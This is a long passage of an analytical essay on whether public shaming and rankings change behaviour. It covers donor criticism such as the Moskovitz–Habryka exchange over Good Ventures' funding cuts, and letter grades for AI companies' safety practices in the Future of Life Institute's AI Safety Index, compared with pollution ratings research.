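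### Why shame works on people who cannot leave

Psychologists usually expect shame to make people hide. Students in the game could not hide, because the same five people stayed together for all 20 rounds. A student could get off the screen only by contributing more than someone else. Samek and Sheremeta make this point, and they warn that people who are free to leave may avoid a charity that publishes its lowest donors.

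Someone who faces exposure can give more, put up with the embarrassment or leave. She has a reason to give more only if she would mind that less than either alternative. The suburban residents could escape the bottom of the list for a few dollars, and walking out of the room in front of seven neighbours would have been more awkward than paying. Giving would cost the philanthropist $2 million, while she can leave at no cost by not replying to a letter.

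Samek and Sheremeta cite class gift campaigns at two Ivy League universities, where graduating students publicised the names of classmates who had not given. More than 99% of the students contributed, compared with about half under the usual approach. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, student gifts are small, and students can't easily leave their class. It is also unknown how they responded when the university wrote to them ten years later, which matters more to the university than the first gift.

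Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, put a money value on how people feel when others can see what they did. Public recognition got people to do more in all of their experiments, which covered exercise and charitable behaviour. But it made the people who did most feel much better and those who did least feel much worse. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of the charity experiment on the original data and got the same results, which confirms the calculations but doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way.

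Because of those losses, people who find exposure painful have the strongest reason to leave, and they are also the people whose behaviour the organiser wanted to change. If an AI safety fund published a ranking of rich technologists by their donations, the generous ones would enjoy it and the others would stop coming to its events. The average gift among those who remained would rise even if nobody gave more, and the fund might conclude that the ranking had worked.

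Some wealthy people can't leave a cause as easily as others. A donor whose closest friends all fund AI safety would lose those friends by leaving, and a founder who has publicly promised to give away half his fortune can't quietly withdraw the promise. Shame is more likely to work on such people, but an advocate who relies on it uses up goodwill that the friends took years to build.

### Ted Turner and the list of the richest

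A billionaire can ignore a letter more easily than a newspaper article, so some advocates criticise the rich in public, where other people will see it. Two well-known cases show what can follow, but we can't tell from either what would have happened without the criticism.

In August 1996 the media owner Ted Turner told the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd that America's richest people would not "loosen up their wads" because they feared slipping down the *Forbes* list of the 400 wealthiest Americans. The remark portrayed his peers as ungenerous and criticised their motives. Turner included himself in the criticism, admitting that his hand had shaken when he signed away $200 million. He suggested one prize to embarrass misers and another to honour givers, and proposed that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett each give away a billion dollars so that they would move down the list together.

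Gates and Buffett did not take up the proposal at the time, but within months the online magazine *Slate* began publishing the Slate 60, an annual ranking of the largest American donors. *Slate* used the flattering part of Turner's idea and left out the list of misers. In September 1997 Turner pledged $1 billion to support the United Nations' work.

The clearest donation to follow Turner's attack was therefore his own. Gates and Buffett later gave away far more than Turner did, and in 2010 they helped to found the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires publicly promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Turner was one of the first to sign. But both men had said before 1996 that they meant to give most of their money away eventually, so there is no good reason to credit the insult for their giving. The insult also evidently didn't stop the three men from cooperating fourteen years later.

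### Elon Musk and the World Food Programme

In October 2021 David Beasley, then head of the United Nations' World Food Programme, told CNN that billionaires should step up "on a one-time basis", naming Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. He said that $6 billion would help 42 million people who would otherwise die. CNN at first reported in its headline that 2% of Musk's wealth could solve world hunger, which Beasley had not claimed.

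Musk replied on Twitter that he would sell Tesla shares at once if the programme could explain "exactly how" $6 billion would solve world hunger and let the public see how the money was spent. Beasley answered that the money would not end hunger but would save those 42 million people, and he offered to meet Musk. In mid-November the programme published a $6.6 billion plan.

Later that month Musk gave away about 5 million Tesla shares, worth roughly $5.7 billion. A regulatory filing disclosed the gift in February 2022 without naming the recipient, and tax records later showed that the shares went to Musk's own foundation. He also faced a very large tax bill for 2021, which gave him a reason to make a charitable gift that year regardless of what Beasley had said.

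Beasley's appeal was milder than Turner's because Beasley said what a rich man could do without explaining why he hadn't done it. The appeal still implied that keeping the money would be hard to defend. Musk disputed the claim about what $6 billion could achieve and set conditions, which put him back in control of the decision. If the appeal did influence the gift, the result resembles the behavior in Steele's theory, in which people repair their self-image through some other good act. The money went to charity in the legal sense, but Beasley did not receive it.

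An AI safety group that challenges a billionaire in this way should have its budget ready before the interview and expect the billionaire to start a rival institute.

### Making generosity a mark of status

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, has tried both approaches. In 2019 he became famous for telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that its wealthy guests talked about philanthropy to avoid talking about taxes. He later co-founded the School for Moral Ambition, which tries to make doing good look like the ambitious choice. Bregman uses "moral ambition" to mean wanting to be among the best, but by a different measure of success. The school recruits students from elite universities who would otherwise go into consulting or finance, and it uses competitive fellowships to attract them, much as those firms do.

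This approach also ranks people, but it invites them to join the top group, as Aschenbrenner's essay did, and someone who declines loses nothing in public. Bregman also avoids asking ambitious people to stop caring about status, which few of them would manage.

The experimental support is mixed, because naming the highest givers worked on the suburban residents but not on the students. None of these people were rich, and unlike Bregman's fellows, none were choosing a career.

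Being open about the method could also weaken it. If a fundraiser tells a donor that a grant will raise her standing, other people may decide that she bought that standing, and she may come to see herself as less altruistic, as Burger and Caldwell's paid petition signers did. An advocate could avoid this by making the grant admirable for reasons unrelated to the donor, such as funding a test that caught a dangerous model before its release, and letting her name appear in the report.

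Selectiveness is harder to copy. A fellowship confers status partly because it rejects most applicants. A donors' circle that worked the same way would have to turn some donors away, which an organisation with five funders is unlikely to do.

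## A major AI safety funder under criticism: Good Ventures, 2024 to 2025

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are among the largest donors to AI safety. In June 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, and Moskovitz spent hours on a public forum answering people who objected. Donors seldom explain themselves to critics at such length. His replies show how one very rich donor experienced criticism. He had already made the cuts, so this exchange can't have caused them, but he also wrote about the years of criticism that came before.

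### A foundation, its adviser and two communities

Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied mainly on Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) to find and assess grants. Moskovitz and Tuna decided whether to fund Open Philanthropy's recommendations. One critic estimated that they gave away about $600 million a year on its advice, to causes including global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI.

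Many of the people they funded belonged to two overlapping communities. Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and careful reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, largely through the forum LessWrong. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe rationalist culture as open to inconvenient truths. Rationalists also practise "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from the reputation of whoever holds it. Oliver Habryka, who became Moskovitz's main critic in the exchange, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong.

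### What the foundation stopped funding

Good Ventures wrote that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking (under about $30 million a year, on the critic's estimate) and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin", and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. The foundation apologised to the affected grantees and admitted that it was very probably passing up good opportunities.

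Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that Good Ventures did not plan to fund work on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. His staff had wanted to explore the field. He also warned that it was risky for whole fields to depend so heavily on one donor.

Neither organisation gave a full list of the cuts. Commenters knew of cuts to work on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on gene editing. AI safety kept its funding, and Moskovitz wrote that it deserved more of his attention. But Habryka reported that Lightcone, which worked on AI safety, could no longer get grants through Open Philanthropy.

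### The argument on the forum

Moskovitz later deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous. An archived copy of his profile still shows his name on many of them, and other people named him when quoting or replying to the rest.

Most people in the discussion were civil, and several thanked Moskovitz. One commenter joked that all but one of the 8.1 billion people on Earth gave less than Moskovitz to the commenter's favourite causes. The commenter also noticed that effective altruists complained about him more than about any other donor.

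The quarrel began when a commenter asked why a grant for digital minds would take up more of the foundation's time than a grant for technical AI safety. "Limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism. Habryka guessed that the couple did not think the abandoned areas were valuable, and that they had strong feelings about anything that could hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in some other damaging way.

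Moskovitz replied that he thought all the areas were valuable on average, but that Habryka was basically right about the downsides. Digital minds research, for example, could make people think that AI safety was about conscious robots, as in the *Terminator* films. Many readers took his reply as an admission that he was protecting his image. He then withdrew part of the comment, writing that everyone had misunderstood it.

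He tried several times to correct that impression. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, he wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said that every new area also caused stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money.

Habryka then made three criticisms of increasing severity:

- Moskovitz was wrong about what would damage the movement, and his judgement was not "remotely accurate".
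- He had given in to threats to his reputation, whereas people respect those who follow an argument to unpopular conclusions. The new policy was "more of a blacklist" than a narrowing of priorities.
- Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were, taken together, "quite bad for the world", and Moskovitz was "causing pretty huge harm".

In the same comment as the last charge, Habryka called Moskovitz smart and said he did not want to alienate him.

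The word "blacklist" hurt Moskovitz because he took it to mean that the foundation had lied about its reasons. "You have a low opinion of our integrity", he wrote. Habryka answered that he had not accused anyone of lying, and they settled this point. Moskovitz explained that he had first tried to remove individual problems "with a scalpel", but couldn't predict from a proposal which grants he would later regret, so he made the cuts in "broad strokes". Habryka accepted that description.

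Moskovitz and Habryka did not settle the larger disagreement. Moskovitz wrote that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values, and added, "I'm only trying to get back into integrity with my own." He also joked about the hostility, confirming that "Oliver dislikes us especially", then apologised for putting words in Habryka's mouth. Habryka said he had laughed.

When someone asked for details of particular decisions, Moskovitz refused, saying that people used any extra information as "additional attack surface area". When some readers assumed he was worried about journalists or political enemies, he replied, "I actually meant attacks from EAs." He said people "quite understandably" wanted to debate exactly where he had drawn the line, and were writing to him privately as well as on the forum. Near the end he wrote that he felt "incapable of being heard correctly" and that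 it had been a mistake to speak up, then apologised for getting frustrated.

### Reputation or conscience?

Habryka first ranked Moskovitz low in insight, then attacked his motives by attributing his conduct to a kind of cowardice. The charge of causing harm is harder to classify because Habryka combined it with praise for Moskovitz's intelligence and concern for the world, though a donor would probably still dislike hearing it.

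Moskovitz objected most persistently to the claim about his motives. Habryka repeated it in 2025 in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, arguing that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024 and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. When a listener replied that Moskovitz had rejected this account as too simple, Habryka maintained that Moskovitz had confirmed most of it and was uncomfortable with what it implied.

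A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, another posting of the same episode, thought Habryka had mistaken a moral objection for a worry about appearances. In the commenter's view, Moskovitz did not want to pay, even indirectly, for people to promote views on race that he considered wrong. The commenter admitted knowing little about the background and was guessing at Moskovitz's motives too.

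Moskovitz's comments give this reading some support. He said he did not want to wake up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" with his money. In *The Long Journey to Doing Good Better*, written before the exchange, he described living day to day by "something more like virtue ethics" than by adding up consequences. Someone who thinks that way could refuse to fund a useful organisation because he dislikes something else it does, even if nobody would ever find out.

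He clearly cared about his reputation too. But telling someone that his moral concerns are really vanity gives him a reason to stop discussing them.

### Five explanations for the cuts

Moskovitz's comments suggest at least five reasons for the cuts, and they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile criticism | Harsh critics lose funding and friendlier grantees keep it | Lightcone lost funding, but so did work on shrimp and wild animals |
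| Low conviction | He drops causes he doubts and keeps stressful ones he believes in | Insect welfare went, while AI safety and political work stayed |
| Distrust of grantees' judgement | He drops groups he distrusts, even if they work on causes he supports | Lightcone lost funding despite working on AI safety |
| Fear of political retaliation | He drops the work most likely to anger powerful people | He continued the political work that worried him |
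| Limited time | He funds a wider range of work once he has more time | Some areas reopened after he left his job as a chief executive |

Low conviction has the clearest support. Moskovitz wrote that the foundation had looked for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". His work in national politics made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and was still doing it. By contrast, he had thought for a long time about whether to help insects as well as chickens, cows and pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him. The insect grants were small, but he preferred to leave them to a donor who felt strongly about them.

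Fear of retaliation alone therefore explains little about the cuts, though it may have left him with less patience for other troubles. It might have affected funding for right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, which he didn't discuss in detail. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this work. A politically active donor could have many other reasons for that, including disagreement.

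Distrust explains why a group working on Moskovitz's favourite cause could still lose his support. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often "to trust by default", and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He came close to ending his relationship with the rationalists as a donor, writing "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it would do more good than harm.

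The evidence is mixed on hostile criticism, the explanation most relevant to advocates. Moskovitz did connect it with the cuts. He wrote that he was withholding details "for the same reason I want to invest in fewer focus areas", and blamed an attitude among effective altruists of "give an inch, fight a mile". But the attacks he had in mind seem to have been mostly constant argument about his decisions, and he considered much of that argument reasonable. Many polite objections could exhaust a donor as much as a few insults, and we can't tell from his comments which he had received more of.

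Lightcone's case is also inconclusive. Habryka said that about fourteen months before the exchange, Open Philanthropy had refused to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. His harshest public remarks to Moskovitz came after Lightcone had lost funding, so they can't explain the loss. Earlier criticism might have contributed, but so might other things Moskovitz disliked about the rationalists.

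In a reply to Muehlhauser, Habryka guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz lowered an organisation's chance of getting money from Good Ventures, and that criticising Open Philanthropy lowered it much less. Critics might receive less money even if nobody punished them, because organisations that hope for a grant have a reason to keep quiet and those that have already lost one do not. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had discouraged people from speaking freely. He wrote that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

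All this evidence comes from a man who had announced that he would "choose to be less legible", so he may have left out his most important reason.

### More time, and some areas reopened

Later events made Moskovitz's explanation that he had limited time more believable than some readers found it in 2024. He was then running Asana, a software company he had co-founded. In 2025 he stepped down as chief executive, partly to concentrate on philanthropy and AI safety. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025, he recalled disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but lacking the time to argue his side.

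On 1 October 2025, about fifteen months after the cuts, an update to Berger's post said that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. The update played down the change on the grounds that Open Philanthropy could by then direct more money from other donors.

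The timing fits the idea that Moskovitz had been too busy, but other things had also changed. Republicans had won the 2024 elections, which gave anyone who wanted AI laws a practical reason to fund people Republicans trusted. Moskovitz may also have found the case for digital minds more persuasive. Muehlhauser had written in November 2024 that the limits on right-of-centre work might shift.

Habryka had argued strongly for digital minds research, so his harshness evidently did not turn Moskovitz against the subject permanently. The update didn't mention the rationalist community, insects or wild animals. If Moskovitz had only been short of time, we might expect some of these to return too. Continuing distrust of the rationalists and doubts about insects would better explain their absence, though a short announcement may not have covered everything.

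He became more worried about AI even as his relations with some of the people who warned about it worsened. He told Stratechery that he had once dismissed the danger as science fiction, then wrote down his assumptions about AI and found that events had proved them wrong. By 2025 he thought the most dangerous systems might arrive soon.

### Did candour attract other donors?

Habryka disputed the suggestion that his community was driving donors away. He named three wealthy supporters of AI safety: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. He believed they had become involved because of the kind of work Good Ventures was now abandoning. Unusual research on wild animals, decision theory and mind uploading had, he thought, shown them that these communities would follow an argument to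 any conclusion. He argued that Moskovitz's retreat would make the field less attractive to the most ethical and intelligent people.

Some historical evidence supports this. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI, began with money from a small group of private donors. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced one of them, Peter Thiel, to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Human extinction from AI seemed a very strange idea at the time, but that did not deter these donors.

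Moskovitz found Habryka's account "counterintuitive". He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders, and he suspected that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He wrote that Habryka could treat the episode as evidence of how his ideas affected the people he hoped to attract, but was instead concluding that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka conceded that he should learn something from having alienated Moskovitz.

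Neither man could show what would have happened otherwise. Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb are easy to name because they gave. Nobody can name the donors who read a strange post about insects and gave to an art museum instead, or those who would have been bored by a more cautious movement.

Even if Habryka was right, his argument applies to unusual ideas, not insults. A researcher can argue that shrimp suffer, or that software might, without calling a donor a coward. Rationalists might object that full candour includes candour about donors, and Habryka evidently believed what he said. That is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't show that being candid about donors brings in money.

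The two men did agree that AI safety needed more donors. Habryka had helped to build grant programmes that let donors fund AI safety without going through Open Philanthropy. He complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged this work and refused to pay for some of it. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists new partnerships among the main themes of 2024. Moskovitz may have responded sympathetically to this blunt complaint because he already wanted more donors.

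### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 a much more powerful critic, David Sacks, attacked the same donors. Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and accused rich effective altruists of buying a propaganda campaign (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

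Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and culture. She had traced more than $1 billion for work on catastrophic risks from AI to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States.

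That comparison can't show that donors caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their politics, media and economies. Much of the billion dollars funded research rather than publicity. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these billionaires emphasise.

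Open Philanthropy's spokesperson began with the benefits of technology and said that AI could speed up science and economic growth. The spokesperson added that leaders "across the political spectrum" recognised the risks, and described the organisation's work as "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan". The reply did not insult Sacks in return or offer to change anything. It was aimed at readers who might otherwise have believed him, and contained little he could quote against the organisation.

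### Allies and opponents

Sacks and Habryka both accused Moskovitz of doing harm. Moskovitz answered Habryka himself, for hours, and ended up frustrated, but Open Philanthropy, which advised him, had a spokesperson respond to Sacks.

A donor may find criticism harder to ignore when it comes from an ally than from an opponent. Moskovitz shared Habryka's concern about AI, and he could hardly answer someone he had funded with a press statement. An attack by Sacks might even raise Moskovitz's standing among people who fear AI. A donor can cut ties with an ally by ending the grant, whereas giving up AI safety to please Sacks would mean abandoning a cause Moskovitz believes in and inviting further attacks. However, Sacks worked for a government that could investigate or penalise a foundation, so if Good Ventures had retreated, we couldn't have told whether the insult or the government's power was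 responsible.

Moskovitz also responded differently to a friendlier outside critic. When his interviewer at Stratechery called effective altruists naive about how the world works, Moskovitz defended them, although some of them had left him feeling a year earlier that nobody could hear him. He said they disagreed among themselves about most things and, as a group, were "not quite that naive".

These comparisons suggest that allies can wear a donor down more than opponents can. But they are seriously flawed, because Sacks attacked work Moskovitz strongly believed in, while Habryka was defending areas and a community Moskovitz already doubted. The difference in Moskovitz's reactions could come entirely from his convictions rather than from who was criticising him.

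In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people there blamed him anyway. A public clarification helped only a little. In 2024 a commenter suggested that he give money to an independent organisation and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz cited the Boudin experience as a reason this arrangement wouldn't protect him. These critics were outsiders, but they too made him warier about paying for things he hadn't chosen. Organisations whose work a donor only half believes in may have the most to lose from a public quarrel, whether supporters or opponents start it.

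## Safety grades for AI companies

Habryka criticised one donor during an argument, whereas the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly ranks whole companies. Since 2024 it has published letter grades for how responsibly the leading AI developers behave, and most have been poor. An F is about as explicit as a ranking message can be, but unlike the letter that ranked the philanthropist, the grades come with a list of what the graders looked at and advice on how to improve.

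The fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies.

### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous models), existential safety (its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, news reports and test results. In April the staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom publish, including their financial ties to outside testers.

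Seven experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, gave each company one letter grade per domain, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0) and averaged each company's grades within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

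| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Answered 2026 survey | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No | No |
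| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No | No |

(Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The other five are American or American-owned.)

Several of these letter grades depend on rounding. The institute seems to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although it appears as a C+ in one sentence of the full report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported three failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe. xAI was the American failure, and a score of 0.7 would have earned it a D-. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

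Companies could also object to the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, cannot check their claims, and has trouble telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little. Some graders also openly criticize the industry. On the web page that presents the grades, the grader David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". An executive could cite any of this to dismiss a low grade, and some of the objections would be fair.

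### Who answers the survey

An insulted donor may stop answering letters, but researchers rarely see it happen. Company response to the survey is a rough public measure of the same reaction, because a company that resents its grade can ignore the next survey.

The 2024 edition graded six companies. Anthropic got a C, the others got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reporting that five companies had answered the survey and calling this "a win for transparency". Four of the five were American, and Meta was not among them. In July 2026 the number was again five, but Meta had joined and xAI did not reply for the first time since the Index began.

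Meta started answering after an F in 2024 and a D in December 2025, while xAI stopped after a D. Z.ai also had a D and kept answering. Low grades therefore did not reliably drive companies away or persuade them to answer. The three companies with the best grades answered both times, perhaps because they had the most to report.

Answering also improves a company's grade. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the experts weighed all ten equally, full marks for it instead of zero would raise the overall score by

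4.0 / 10 / 6 ≈ 0.07

That would have raised xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.72, and its grade from an F to a D-. Survey answers can help in other domains too, since a company that hasn't published its whistleblower policy can describe it to the graders. Some of Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth may be due to better reporting rather than safer AI.

A company can dispute some of the Index's evidence and still take part. Z.ai filled in the survey even though it publicly denies American allegations, included in the Index, that it has ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba Cloud, which makes the same denial, did not fill it in.

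### What companies changed between editions

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the purpose of the 2024 grades was "not to shame anybody". In its two-page summary of the 2026 edition, the institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also tells each company how to raise its future scores with what its website calls "relatively modest effort".

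Some companies have since done things that the Index rewards. Meta published a more detailed safety framework. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models. But the institute itself links the new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish such frameworks. Readers can't tell from a framework's text whether the company was responding to the Index, California law or European law.

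The last column of the table shows that all five American companies have published a safety framework and none of the others has. The institute had already graded the three Chinese companies, so bad grades were not enough to make them publish one. (Mistral was new to the Index and had not had time to respond.) The American companies faced both grades and a California law requiring a framework. This suggests that the law mattered more, but the comparison is rough. Some of the American companies had published frameworks before the law required it, and a Chinese company may not care much what an American nonprofit thinks.

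Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped what may be their most important commitment, a pledge to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. In some cases, they made a pause depend on what competitors do. The graders condemned these changes, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place.

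Answering a survey or publishing a policy takes some staff time, whereas a company that paused development on its own could lose its position in the market. A grade could plausibly persuade an executive to answer the survey or publish the policy, but not to pause. If so, grades can rise without the companies becoming any safer.

The next edition of the Index will be even harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies lose marks for lacking independent audits, so their grades for this should improve whether or not any executive has read the Index.

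### One researcher's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman ran a smaller version of the same idea, AI Lab Watch, which he started in 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He listed actions that companies should take to prevent a catastrophe, collected public information about what they were doing, and scored them. He later redid the content from scratch, as he describes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, and readers could click through the table of scores.

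His standards were high. No company scored more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable government hackers, or more than 14% for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse.

When Stein-Perlman launched the site, he called it a beta version, wrote that he "basically" endorsed its content, and asked readers to tell him what was wrong or missing. One reader of the later version liked the breakdown but called the percentages guesswork, and asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. Several others disagreed with the complaint. The question is a good one because 37% looks like a measurement even when it summarises one person's judgement. The institute's score of 2.66 has a similar problem, though it averages several people's judgements.

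In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason in the notice. The institute still uses his list of the companies' safety research, with newer work added.

His scorecard had published criteria, as the Index does, but nobody updated it, so a company could not improve its rank. The Index comes out about twice a year, so a company with a D knows that journalists will see its next grade in a few months. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described the December edition to *Fortune* readers as a report card that no tech company would want to display.

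### Polluters with bad ratings

Nine companies are too few to show what effect grades have, and there is no similar group of ungraded AI companies to compare them with. Research on pollution has better comparisons. KLD Research and Analytics rated American companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. In 2001 it began rating all of the 1,000 largest public companies, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000. It chose companies by size, so they could not volunteer for a rating or avoid one.

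Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied this expansion in *How firms respond to being rated*, an earlier version of which was titled *Shamed and Able*. Firms that newly received poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. The researchers expected the strongest response from firms that could improve at low cost or had more to gain from improving.

Improving could cost very little. One manufacturer released less copper after it reduced its wire-cutting margin of error from 10% to 7%. A chemicals firm had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. These steps are closer in cost to answering a survey than to pausing the development of a new model.

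Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, followed 252 firms through the same expansion, from 2000 to 2004. They compared each firm's emissions over time, which removes fixed differences between firms, and used firms without ratings to account for the general decline in pollution. Their estimates are in logarithms, which we can convert to percentages:

- poor rating: 1 − e^(−1.79) ≈ 83% lower emissions than without a rating
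- good, mixed or neutral rating: 1 − e^(−2.58) ≈ 92% lower

These figures are too large to take literally. On Sharkey and Bromley's scale, a firm that cuts its emissions from 1,000 pounds to zero improves as much as one that cuts them from a million pounds to 1,000. A few small polluters reaching zero could account for much of the average.

Firms with acceptable ratings, most of them neutral, improved at least as much as firms with bad ones, which doesn't match Chatterji and Toffel's result. Perhaps companies respond to being watched, whatever their rating. If so, an advocate could get much of the benefit of a ranking without humiliating anyone.

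Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether firms respond more when their competitors are rated too. The table shows how much a firm's emissions differed for each additional percentage point in the share of its competitors that were rated. Asterisks again mark statistically significant differences.

| Firm's own rating | Lightly regulated industry | Heavily regulated industry | Less competitive industry | More competitive industry |
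|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | +10% | −26%* | +8% | −32%* |
| Good, mixed or neutral | −9%* | −11%* | −7%* | −11%* |
| None | 0% | −7%* | −2% | −1% |

The same caution about logarithms applies. Poor ratings also make up only about 70 of the 854 yearly records, so the most dramatic numbers come from the least data. Still, in the first row, firms with poor ratings cut emissions as more of their competitors received ratings where regulators were strict or competition was strong. There was no sign that they did so elsewhere.

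Managers did not have to like the raters to respond to them. Sharkey and Bromley also describe research on American law schools, which denounced the *U.S. News* rankings when they first appeared. Applicants and employers used the rankings anyway, so the schools tried to raise their rank, sometimes in ways that did students little obvious good. An AI company could likewise object to a safety grade and still work to improve it, but the law schools also show that an institution can raise its rank without improving much else.

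Good ratings carry their own risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research in which companies gave less to charity after a rating agency called them generous. The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and did not want the extra scrutiny. (That is a different explanation from moral licensing.)

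Anthropic has had some of that scrutiny. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted Anthropic's first place in the Index with a reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Iran. An executive who reads such a story may doubt the value of ranking first. Still, the firms with acceptable ratings in Sharkey and Bromley's data kept cutting pollution, and a C+ is only modest praise.

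### Does a way to climb make the difference?

One explanation for these results is that people can act on a low rank if it comes with published criteria and a realistic way to improve. Meta's staff could look up why the company got a D and fix some of the problems before July. The philanthropist who reads "you have not understood it" can change only her opinion, so she may dismiss the writer as arrogant instead.

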